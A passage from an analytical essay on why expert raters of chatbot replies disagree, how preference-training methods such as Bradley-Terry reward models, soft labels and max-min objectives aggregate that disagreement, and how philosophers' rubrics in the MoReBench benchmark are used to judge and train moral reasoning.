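The interviews make framework disagreement likely in this case, but the numbers are weaker evidence for it than they seem. C gave a score of 2 on boundaries to 332 of the 360 answers, or 92%. The paper reports that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but this is only slightly above C's overall rate, so it is little evidence of direct opposition. The negative alpha arises in much the same way as in the example of the expert who gives every reply a 2.

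A constant difference in strictness would also disappear if the experts compared answers instead of scoring them. But C's comparisons would have added little on boundaries, because C would have given both answers in a random pair a 2 about 85% of the time.

Vague instructions could explain part of the split. The scale reserved a 4 for answers that clearly stated the chatbot's role and recommended professional care where needed. It described a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. An answer that recommended a doctor and didn't overstep, but never mentioned being an AI, fitted neither description. One more sentence on how to score such answers might have brought A's and C's scores together, but whoever wrote it would have had to decide whether chatbots must disclose that they are AI. A and C disagree about that, and they could apply the same rule while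 still disagreeing about whether it is a good one.

On the harm scale, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 suggest that C saw less harm in the answers than the other experts did. The paper interprets these scores as a sign that C saw more harm, and uses them as evidence that C's outlook was consistent. If C used the scale correctly, the scores are evidence against that claim, and if C reversed the scale, they reflect an error rather than a clinical philosophy.

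The low ICCs may also be partly due to the answers being similar in quality, since most of the average scores here were around 4. When answers vary little in quality, the ICC falls even if raters judge them accurately.

Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so it's unclear whether the scores reflect settled views or passing impressions. The raters also lacked context, because the prompts were synthetic and showed them only one message and one reply. As Rater B put it, "I might imagine a different person than you do." A longer conversation would have answered some of the raters' questions, but it would also have given them more to disagree about.

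A study of three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't show how common these outlooks are. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and call for replication, which seems right. The study shows that qualified people can disagree badly and consistently after reasonable preparation, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from outlook.

### Why other studies find more agreement

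The two therapists who checked PsyCoPref agreed on 87% of the pairs. With two replies in random order, they would agree by chance about 50% of the time, so kappa would be about 0.74. But Zhang and colleagues had already dropped the pairs with similar scores, where the therapists' outlooks would matter most.

OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, and calls this fair reliability. It doesn't publish the share of responses they approved, so outsiders can't calculate kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If the clinicians approved half, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approved 85%, it would be between −0.14 and 0.10. The first range is more plausible, because OpenAI picked conversations in which models were likely to fail. Clinicians would probably agree more often about ordinary conversations, but only because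 most of the answers would be fine.

How much experts agree depends on the question they are asked as well as on the choice of answers. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated the same health summaries on several qualities. The ICC for their average score was 0.653 for relevance, but −0.088 for whether the reasoning was justifiable, which indicates no reliable agreement.

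Experts tend to agree more on concrete questions. Five experts scored diagnoses and prescriptions in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), and the ICC for their average ranged from 0.748, for instructions on taking the medicine, to 0.940, for the Western diagnosis. The gap between these figures and the psychiatrists' is smaller than it looks, because these are for an average of five people and correspond to about 0.37 and 0.76 for a single expert. An average over nine psychiatrists like those in Jafari and colleagues' study would reach 0.77 overall and count as excellent.

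Even so, 0.76 for one expert is far higher than any value the psychiatrists reached. A diagnosis either fits the case or doesn't, but each rater has to decide what counts as "empathy".

VERA-MH, developed by the mental health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial with 15 clinicians, in which two clinicians rating the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. The clinicians had received little training, and the rating options were not clearly distinct.

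The company then rewrote the scoring guide and tried again. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports that six clinicians trained together and filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and the researchers gave general feedback after every 30. Alpha was 0.77, and two clinicians now differed only 17% of the time. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), a later description of the test, narrower questions and a step-by-step structure also helped LLM judges agree with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other.

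The conversations and the group of clinicians changed between the two trials, so clearer instructions may not explain all of the improvement in the clinicians' agreement. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health and may share its approach. Still, much of the early disagreement about suicide, one of the topics that had divided the psychiatrists most, was clearly avoidable.

Some of the new agreement exists because the scoring guide already settled questions that divide experts. Under the guide, failing to tell users that they are talking to an AI is rated "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm, a compromise between raters A and C. Clinicians who follow the guide will give the same rating whatever they privately think. The remaining disagreements were often severe. In 27.5% of them, one clinician chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm".

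Experts may differ even over which values a case involves. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians read 50 clinical dilemmas and marked whether each possible choice promoted a given value, violated it or did not affect it. Pairs of physicians gave the same mark 59% of the time, and alpha was 0.527. Most disagreements were about whether a choice affected a value, and physicians seldom disagreed about whether the effect was good or bad. Two geriatricians might similarly agree that answer A respects the father's autonomy, while only one thinks it affects his safety.

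So an agreement figure applies to the particular answers, questions and raters it came from. A developer can't use the 87% from PsyCoPref or the 0.77 from VERA-MH as a measure of how much therapists would agree about the daughter's question.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

None of these studies tested whether experts would give the same answer twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported measuring this consistency.

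Ghafouri and colleagues checked two public datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The researchers took pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

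The PRISM figure is uncertain. It rises to about 55% with a broader selection of pairs, and in more than half of the 136 inconsistent pairs the chatbot's replies differed, so giving them different scores was not a contradiction. But in 44 of the pairs, the prompt, reply and model were all the same, and the two scores still differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

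The PluriHarms evidence is cleaner because people rated the requests themselves. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. The rate was 24% for the reactor requests and 5% for two harmless questions about executives at a bank, so the average could easily change with more pairs.

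The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistencies don't cancel out. Removing these raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. No one has tested whether a reward model trained without them would be better.

These were general raters, and experts may waver less. A geriatrician who has discussed living alone with hundreds of families has probably already formed a view, and Rater C's scores on boundaries were very consistent. But the philosophers who changed their verdicts with the order of the cases were also experts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when people wavered over value-laden replies, several reasonable standards usually applied, such as whether a neutral answer was balanced or evasive. Several standards also apply to the daughter's question, and expertise may give a rater more of them to waver between.

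Unless experts judge some of the same pairs of answers twice, nobody can tell how much of their disagreement comes from different views and how much from slips. Suppose two experts agree on 74 of 100 pairs, and each would repeat her own choice 80% of the time. Two equally consistent experts with identical views would also agree only 80% of the time, if their slips were independent. Agreement on 74 pairs would then mean that the first two experts hold different views on about 10 of the 100 pairs, and that about 18 of their 26 disagreements are slips. If each repeated her choice 95% of the time, only about 4 of the 26 would be slips. At two minutes a pair and $150 an hour, having a geriatrician judge 100 of her old pairs again would cost $500.

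## How training handles disagreement among experts

Suppose that 100 geriatricians compare answer A (respect his wish) with answer B (arrange the move) and split 50 to 50. Half of them may be convinced that A is right and half that B is, or perhaps none of them minds which reply the daughter gets and each picked one more or less at random. The Bradley-Terry model gives A and B the same score in both cases, so the scores can't be used to distinguish strong disagreement from indifference.

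Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that real reward models failed to identify the pairs of replies that sharply divided raters. They obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets, in which raters disagreed about the better reply in 39% and 24% of pairs. They tested whether a small gap between the two replies' scores identified the sharply divided pairs. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every vote instead of the majority's choice did not help. These were general raters, and many of their disagreements concerned length or format, but the mechanism is the same for experts.

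### From 55% to 88%

Optimisation then enlarges even a small lead, as it did with the earlier 7-to-3 vote. If 55 of the 100 geriatricians prefer A to B, the score gap is $\ln(55/45)$, or 0.20. Under the exact solution given earlier, the trained model's odds of writing A over B are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{55}{45}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

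If 55% of experts prefer one of two answers and 45% prefer the other, and the model starts out equally likely to give either, training with $\beta = 0.1$ moves the odds to $(55/45)^{10}$, or about 7.4 to 1, in favor of the majority's answer. The model then gives that answer 88% of the time.

The starting probabilities are rarely equal, though, and a strong leaning in the starting model can outweigh the experts' majority. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that such leanings are common. When they sampled two replies to the same prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model, the model usually gave nearly all the probability to one of them.

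Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, so that a perfectly optimized model would reproduce the reward model's 55 to 45 split. Applying the bonus to all text made a small model write gibberish, because nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless and the reward model can't score them reliably. A version that gives the bonus only for text that the starting model would plausibly produce reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for one model and 41% for another.

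An adviser should not necessarily match the split among experts. If it did, then of 100 daughters with the same question, 55 would hear A, 45 would hear B, and none would learn that experts disagree.

### How a compromise wins

A third, cautious answer, C, gives no recommendation and refers the daughter to a professional. Suppose that 55% of geriatricians rank the answers A, C, B, and 45% rank them C, B, A.

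Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as a geriatrician's camp. They prove that with hidden context, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores an answer by the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

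| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 0% | 22.5% |
| C | 45% | 100% | – | 72.5% |

A majority of geriatricians prefer A to B, and a majority prefer A to C, but the reward model scores C highest. The best-fitting scores are about 1.5 for C, 1.0 for A and 0 for B, so the reward model predicts that 63% of geriatricians prefer C to A, when only 45% do. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, the trained model would write C about 200 times as often as A.

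This result depends on including answer B, although nobody ranks B first. Without B, A beats C by 55 to 45. So the winner between two serious answers can depend on which weak answers the developer happened to include.

C is a defensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But a developer who saw the trained model's replies might conclude that geriatricians want chatbots to be cautious, when most wanted a recommendation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that the statistics of the loss can produce models that feel like "the safe average", even without deliberate safety training.

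The theorem assumes unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs. If raters compared A with C far more often than they compared either with B, A would win. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reply that under plausible assumptions RLHF does respect majorities. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), one of these assumptions is that a single evaluator labels each comparison. A lot of cheap preference data fits this assumption, but data from a project that pays several experts to judge the same pair to see where they disagree does not.

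Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under Borda counting. Suppose the larger camp guesses that C will win and ranks the answers A, B, C, falsely placing B above C. The Borda counts become 55% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C, so A wins. If the smaller camp responds by ranking them B, C, A, then B wins with 72.5%, even though every geriatrician prefers C to B. Experts with strong convictions who know how a developer will use their rankings have a reason to misreport them.

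Comparisons also leave out how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training removes the information, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the few who needed it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Similarly, one expert's mild preference about a reply's tone counts as much as another's fear that the reply will cause a death.

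### Cleaning up the labels first

The simplest responses leave the training method alone and settle disagreements before training starts.

In adjudication, a senior expert decides whenever two raters disagree, as a third expert did for Zhongjing. This works when one rater has made a mistake, because the senior expert can point to the sentence that the rater missed. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it can resolve differences in outlook like those among their three psychiatrists, since one of them would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. They base this on interviews and didn't train a model on adjudicated labels. A simple safeguard is to have the senior expert write down what the overruled colleague got wrong. If the senior expert can't name anything, the disagreement probably didn't come from an error.

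Majority vote is a good way to find facts. If each geriatrician is right about a drug interaction 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. When there is no fact to find, the vote only shows which camp is larger. Coyne notes that majority rule can still be fair in such cases, because people who lose one vote may win the next. That reason doesn't apply to a camp that loses every vote on the same issue.

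On the daughter's question, the outcome depends on the size of the panel. If all the geriatricians voted on each pair, A would beat both rivals and training would favour A. But a developer can usually afford only about three experts per question, and a random panel of three geriatricians would have a majority for A only 57% of the time. Over many similar questions, the majority labels would be split much like individual votes, and C would still win. Panels would need about 19 members for A to win.

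**Dropping contested items.** HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, also left out samples on which raters disagreed widely. This easily removes some noise. But the geriatricians all agree only that C is better than B, so after filtering, the model would learn nothing about A from their votes. Its answer to the daughter would depend on what it had learned from easier questions.

Dropping unreliable raters is more precise than dropping contested questions, but it requires some repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained little or none of the variation in raters' consistency, so a developer can't avoid unreliable raters by recruiting a particular kind of person.

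### Keeping the disagreement in the data

**Soft labels.** Instead of marking A as the winner, the developer records that 55% of raters preferred it. The loss for the pair becomes

$$-\,0.55 \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) \;-\; 0.45 \log \sigma(r_B - r_A),$$

which is lowest at a gap of 0.20. Entering 100 votes as 100 separate pairs has the same effect. With a majority label, by contrast, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so nothing in that pair stops the reward model from becoming certain.

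In tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, keeping every vote made one reward model less confident. On pairs where nobody had opposed the majority's choice, its average confidence in whichever reply it scored higher fell from 79% to 67%. But the votes on those pairs gave no grounds for lower confidence, and the model's score gaps remained useless for finding disputes. Soft labels also do not change the amplification or the Borda result, and they need several experts per question, since three votes can only give shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

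A developer can train one reward model for each expert or group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this even when the groups aren't known in advance. Its algorithm alternates between estimating which group each rater belongs to and refitting each group's reward model to its members' choices. The paper also proves a lower limit on how badly a single reward model serves a group, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks. In a test with film reviews, most raters cared about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity. Training on a single reward produced very positive text without regard for brevity.

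This method would keep the psychiatrists' standards separate instead of blending them into one that no psychiatrist holds. However, each model would learn from only part of a small and expensive dataset, and someone would still have to decide which model should guide each reply. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they start rating. The groups would then correspond to recognisable professional positions, which are easier to choose between than clusters found by an algorithm.

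**A distribution of scores.** Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model estimate a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each answer. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some experts love and others hate should get a wide spread, and one that everybody finds passable a narrow one. A single evenly split pair still reveals nothing, because equal means give 50% whatever the spread. The spread shows up only across many comparisons, for example when A often loses to an answer that C always beats.

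They tested the idea on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to distinguish the two. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% when they combined the two, so the method detected the mixture. They also tested replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a model. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Judging each reply by the low end of its score distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

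Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the score for spotting divisive pairs to between 0.58 and 0.65 by using a different training loss. That is better than guessing but too weak to rely on for individual questions. The pessimistic rule also has a drawback for advice. It penalises an answer for being controversial whether or not its critics are right, so it would rank a frank recommendation that some experts dislike below a bland one that nobody minds.

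**Max-min objectives.** Chakraborty and colleagues use their separate reward models to help whichever group the language model serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big],$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$. For the daughter's question, A is the worst answer for one camp and B for the other, so if the model must always give the same answer, C wins again.

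Protecting a minority is attractive when its members have a legitimate claim, but the same protection would go to experts who are out of date, such as a camp that believed a dementia diagnosis ends a patient's right to choose. Bradley-Terry scores also have no natural zero, so which group counts as worst served depends on how the developer aligns the groups' scales. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences with less computation, adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

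The same geriatricians can therefore produce quite different advice:

| Rule | Result for the daughter's question |
|---|---|
| A senior expert decides | A or C, depending on the expert's camp |
| Majority of all the experts on each pair | A |
| Majority of panels of three | C |
| Contested pairs dropped | C over B, and nothing about A |
| Every vote kept, one score per answer | C |
| One reward model per camp | A for one camp, C for the other |
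| Pessimistic end of a distribution | C |
| Max-min with one fixed answer | C |

### Does the rule matter in practice?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models on the same ratings combined in different ways. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender, with about three people per reply. The raters disagreed on 85% of the replies. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings, combined in five ways, and used GPT-4o-mini to grade the results.

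| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The choice between these methods also mattered more than the raters' gender. Toxicity differed by 0.084 between the two methods, while models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's.

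Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The consensus result is weak evidence for this, because requiring full agreement left roughly 260 of the 1,761 replies, and a model trained on so little data would probably improve less anyway. Averaging erases the disagreement by giving each reply a single number, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The benefit may have come from keeping the strength of the ratings. An average still reflects one person's view that a reply was extremely toxic, which a majority vote can discard. Three people using a five-point scale also often have no majority.

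The experiment shows that the choice of rule can substantially change a model's behaviour. But its raters were lay people judging toxicity, for which a lower score was always better. The daughter's question has no such scale, so the experiment can't show which rule gives better advice when experts disagree.

### One winner or several acceptable answers?

All of these rules are meant to find the best answer, but an expert may think that two answers are both fine. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let raters approve more than one answer. Twenty Malaysians judged replies to 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three replies, and three raters marked each reply as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, a majority approved at least two replies, so choosing a single winner would have discarded at least one reply that most raters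 found acceptable.

That figure is less striking than it looks because the participants accepted 65% of all the replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one reply approved by a majority. Chua and colleagues give examples of people who had coherent reasons for accepting a reply that would have lost, but the figure doesn't show that this was typical. They also did not train a model.

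Asking experts which of two replies they would be willing to send would help distinguish disagreement from indifference, which the gap between the replies' scores does not. If half of the geriatricians would send only reply A and half would send only reply B, the profession is divided. If nearly all of them would send either, it is indifferent. An expert who has just compared the two replies could answer the question in a few seconds.

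### Changing the answer instead

A developer can also train the model to give a different kind of reply instead of choosing among A, B and C.

**Laying out the defensible options.** This kind of reply tells the daughter that some clinicians would put her father's right to take risks first and others would put his safety first, explains why, and says what would favor one choice over the other in her case. Answer C, by contrast, lists considerations without helping her decide. Experts from both camps could correct the draft until each camp accepts the description of its own view. If both camps then ranked the new reply first, it would win under every rule in the table. This might fail, because an expert who thinks it is plainly wrong to move a capable man against his will may object to presenting that as an option.

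**Asking for missing context.** If the geriatricians disagree because they assume different facts about the father, the model should ask, "Does he understand what could go wrong if he lives alone?" The legal study described earlier found that advanced models rarely point out missing facts, and automatic grading may make this worse. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a language model grade replies to ambiguous requests, replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. In a small set of benchmark examples, a reply that asked a question lost five times out of six. A developer who trains a model on such grades may teach it to stop asking, unless experts explicitly reward good questions.

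**Following a stated policy.** The developer can choose one professional standard, publish it and have raters apply it. For example, the policy might be that the model never recommends overriding a relative's wish before someone has assessed the relative's capacity to decide. The raters will then agree more, as the clinicians did under VERA-MH's scoring guide, but their agreement isn't evidence that the policy is right. The advantage over averaging is that outsiders can see the choice and object to it. Jafari and colleagues argue that developers should disclose which expert perspectives shaped a system and acknowledge that others exist.

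### Users in crisis

A good objection to laying out the options in an emergency is that a person who is suicidal tonight doesn't need a survey of clinical opinion. This matters because replies about suicide and self-harm were among those the psychiatrists disagreed about most.

Giving one clear reply means choosing between the experts' outlooks, and pooling their ratings settles that choice without anyone examining it. Jafari and colleagues warn that a chatbot that quickly ends the conversation and refers people elsewhere may cut off someone with no other support, while one that keeps talking may fail someone in immediate danger. Staff at a crisis line know roughly who will contact them and can give more weight to experts whose approach suits those people. A general chatbot can't tell whether the next user wants coping tips or is in immediate danger, and Jafari and colleagues regard switching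 approach during a conversation as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, they recommend that strong disagreement among experts lead to more cautious behaviour or review by a person.

Developers need a record of expert disagreement to plan how a model should respond to users in crisis, even though those users shouldn't see it. The policy has to be ready beforehand, and the disputed cases show where it needs the most thought. Part of the policy can be based on specific steps that clinicians agree on fairly well, such as asking directly about suicidal thoughts.

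Outside emergencies, clarity and candour conflict less than the objection implies. The model could tell the daughter, "Don't move him yet. Ask his doctor this week whether he understands the risk. If he doesn't, start arranging the move." This is one clear answer that includes the two camps' main concerns as conditions.

### Matching the response to the cause

No single rule suits all four sources of disagreement.

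| Source of disagreement | Response that fits | Response to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Error or fatigue | Repeat the rating, take a majority vote or ask a senior expert; drop what stays unclear | Separate reward models for each rater, which would learn the slips |
| Vague instructions | Rewrite the instructions and rate again | Any way of combining the old labels, since they answer different questions |
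| Missing context | Add the context to the prompt, or train the model to ask for it | Majority vote, which rewards guessing the commoner situation |
| Framework disagreement | Lay out the options or adopt a published policy; keep labels separate by outlook | Adjudication, dropping the item, or an average that nobody chose |

When the labels arrive, developers often won't know why the experts disagreed, so they should store every vote with an anonymous rater code and a short reason. They can use those records later to calculate a majority or a soft label, or to train a separate reward model, but they can't recover the individual votes from a file that contains only "A is better".

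## Training models to give ethical advice

An ethicist can think an argument is good and still reject its conclusion. For example, one argument for answer B (arrange the move) is that a bad fall could permanently end the father's independence, so a move he dislikes may protect more of what he cares about. An ethicist who favours answer A (respect his wish) may say that anyone advising the family should take this argument seriously, and still advise the daughter to leave him at home.

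A developer can ask an ethicist for two kinds of label. A verdict label records which recommendation she prefers. A reasoning label records how well a reply is argued, for example whether it mentions that the father may still be able to make this decision. Suppose ten ethicists split evenly between the recommendations in replies A and B, but all think both replies are well argued. The two replies get equal verdict scores, and only the reasoning labels show that the ethicists agree about the quality of the arguments.

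Verdict labels can also reward bad arguments. Suppose a reply advises the daughter to respect her father's wish because old people rarely hurt themselves when they fall. An ethicist who cares most about autonomy may still prefer it to a reply that recommends the move. Training would then make the false claim more likely along with the recommendation. Doctors can also prefer a badly argued reply because they agree with its conclusion, but medical conclusions are easier to check later.

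### Substitutes for ethicists' preferences

No developer appears to have published a set of ethicists' preferences and trained a language model on it, so researchers have used substitutes. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) looked for data to train a model to follow a moral theory, found none suitable and built their own.

The simplest approach is to train on ordinary preference data. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) gave four models 983 short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked whether each act was against human morality. On average, the models missed 56.8% of the wrongs before training on general-purpose preferences, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. But every act described was wrong, so a model that condemned everything would have had a perfect score.

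Another substitute is a pair of actions, one plainly moral and one plainly immoral. *Histoires Morales* (2025) used such pairs in French with DPO and showed that preference training can shift a model's moral leanings in either direction, depending on which action the pairs mark as preferred. Such pairs don't help much with the daughter's question, where neither option is plainly immoral.

More recent projects have tried to teach models moral reasoning using labels written by language models, a model's evaluations of its own arguments, or criteria that philosophers wrote for a test.

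### MoReBench

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest body of philosophers' judgments made for language models. It is a test rather than a set of preference pairs. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, more than half of them from the United States. Of the 53, 64% had doctorates (counting law degrees), and the rest had a lower degree and relevant professional experience.

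The experts wrote scoring criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. In 59% of the dilemmas, someone asks for advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal a friend cooked as a kindness. In the others, the model itself has to act. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, and there are 23,018 in all. About 39% of the criteria concern noticing what matters, 24% weighing those things against each other, and the rest clarity, usefulness and avoiding harm.

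The expert gives each criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A rubric for the daughter's question might give +3 for asking whether the father can understand the risk, +2 for weighing the distress of a forced move against the danger of a fall, and −3 for advising her to trick him into moving. Fewer than one criterion in ten has a negative weight.

A second expert with a record of writing good rubrics then reviewed each list and could add or change criteria. The research team checked the result. This process catches oversights and reduces the effect of one person's bias. But because the reviewer starts from the first expert's list, it can't show how far two philosophers would have agreed working independently.

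Experts do agree on whether a response meets a criterion. When two experts independently graded responses from three models on 100 dilemmas, their kappa was 0.75. They agreed far more than the three psychiatrists who scored whole answers, although the questions they graded were much narrower. This result supports the idea that reasoning labels can be reliable in ethics even where verdicts are not.

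### Do the criteria favour a conclusion?

A label for reasoning quality is useful only if it doesn't depend on the conclusion being argued for. Chiu and colleagues tested this on 30 dilemmas. One group of experts wrote a strong, a middling and a weak essay for a randomly assigned conclusion, and a second group wrote a strong essay for the opposite conclusion. The two sets of strong essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, not a significant difference, while scores did differ between strong, middling and weak essays.

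The second result is good evidence that the criteria respond to the quality of an argument. The first is weaker evidence of neutrality than it looks, because comparing the two groups' averages can't reveal a bias toward each rubric author's preferred conclusion. If every rubric gave 0.64 to a strong essay for that conclusion and 0.44 to a strong essay against it, both groups would still average about 0.54. Chance decided which conclusion the first group defended, so each group would have defended the preferred one about half the time. Comparing the two essays within each dilemma could reveal the bias, and the 30 pairs already exist.

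So the check suggests only that, on average, good essays scored about equally well whichever group wrote them, and that both sides received some respectable scores. The rubric for a particular dilemma could still favour A or B.

### Are the criteria too demanding?

Chiu and colleagues tested leading models of 2025 and found that the models mostly avoided harmful recommendations but met fewer than half of the criteria about weighing considerations against each other. The researchers mainly graded thinking traces, the text a model writes before its answer, but the daughter would normally read only the answer.

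Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. The philosophers had to list everything a good analysis should contain, while the models had to write an analysis, and no sensible analysis contains everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' task of writing rubrics. On 100 dilemmas, rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84% to 89% of the content of the human rubrics, weighted by importance. The same models' ordinary responses had scored 68% to 72%.

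The models also listed points that the philosophers had left out. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the human side, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 criteria that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosopher's. Much of the surplus concerns presentation, such as framing the dilemma evenly or connecting the reasons to the conclusion. Without that category, the ratio of model-only to philosopher-only criteria falls from about 2.3 to about 1.6. The philosophers added slightly more criteria than the models did on consequences, harms and benefits.

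They also complain that many criteria are worded too strictly. MoReBench told its experts to write criteria that most good responses would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria (44%) as breaking this rule and proposed looser versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. A flagged criterion might require a solution to be "suitable and humane", or require a response to raise a point and also explain how it changes the conclusion. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

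Chiu and colleagues could reply that knowing what to consider is different from using it to reach a recommendation, and that people who ask for advice need a model that can do the latter. Zhu and Lazar accept this distinction and concede that rubrics can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it.

They could also point out that Llama 3.2, with only 3 billion parameters, captured 81% of the human content, and that an early 7-billion-parameter Mistral captured 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perhaps moral considerations are easy to list, or perhaps a lenient judge will match a long list of general criteria to most of what a philosopher wrote. Either way, the leading models' scores of 84% to 89% are weak evidence that they reason especially well.

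The rewriting is open to challenge too. Scores were bound to rise once the criteria were loosened, so the rise doesn't prove that the original demands were unreasonable. A philosopher who asks for an explanation of how a point bears on the conclusion may be asking for a skill that models lack. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three judges that Zhu and Lazar compared, so a different judge would probably have flagged fewer criteria.

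These replies have limits. The benchmark's own rules required general criteria, and a criterion tied to one line of argument would penalise a good response that took another. The original, stricter wording also didn't separate strong models from weak ones. Before the rewrite, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 69.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 70.2%, and the gap should have been larger if the criteria measured a skill that needs a capable model.

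Zhu and Lazar say that without human scores on the same task, nobody can tell whether 60% is a poor result. The philosophers' own essays offer a comparison, though neither side makes much of it. The strong essays in the check above scored only 0.53 and 0.55. Chiu and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 100, which would put the essays at about 54%, but their printed formula runs from −1 to 1, which would mean that the essays satisfied about 77% of the weighted criteria. The essays were also only about 500 words long. On either scale, trained philosophers missed a good deal of what other philosophers had marked as important, so a model that misses some of it isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

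### Training on the philosophers' criteria

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, turned MoReBench into a training reward. Their reward is the weighted share of positive criteria that a response meets, minus the weighted share of negative criteria that it triggers:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\, j_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i} \;-\; \frac{\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|\, j_i}{\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i|},$$

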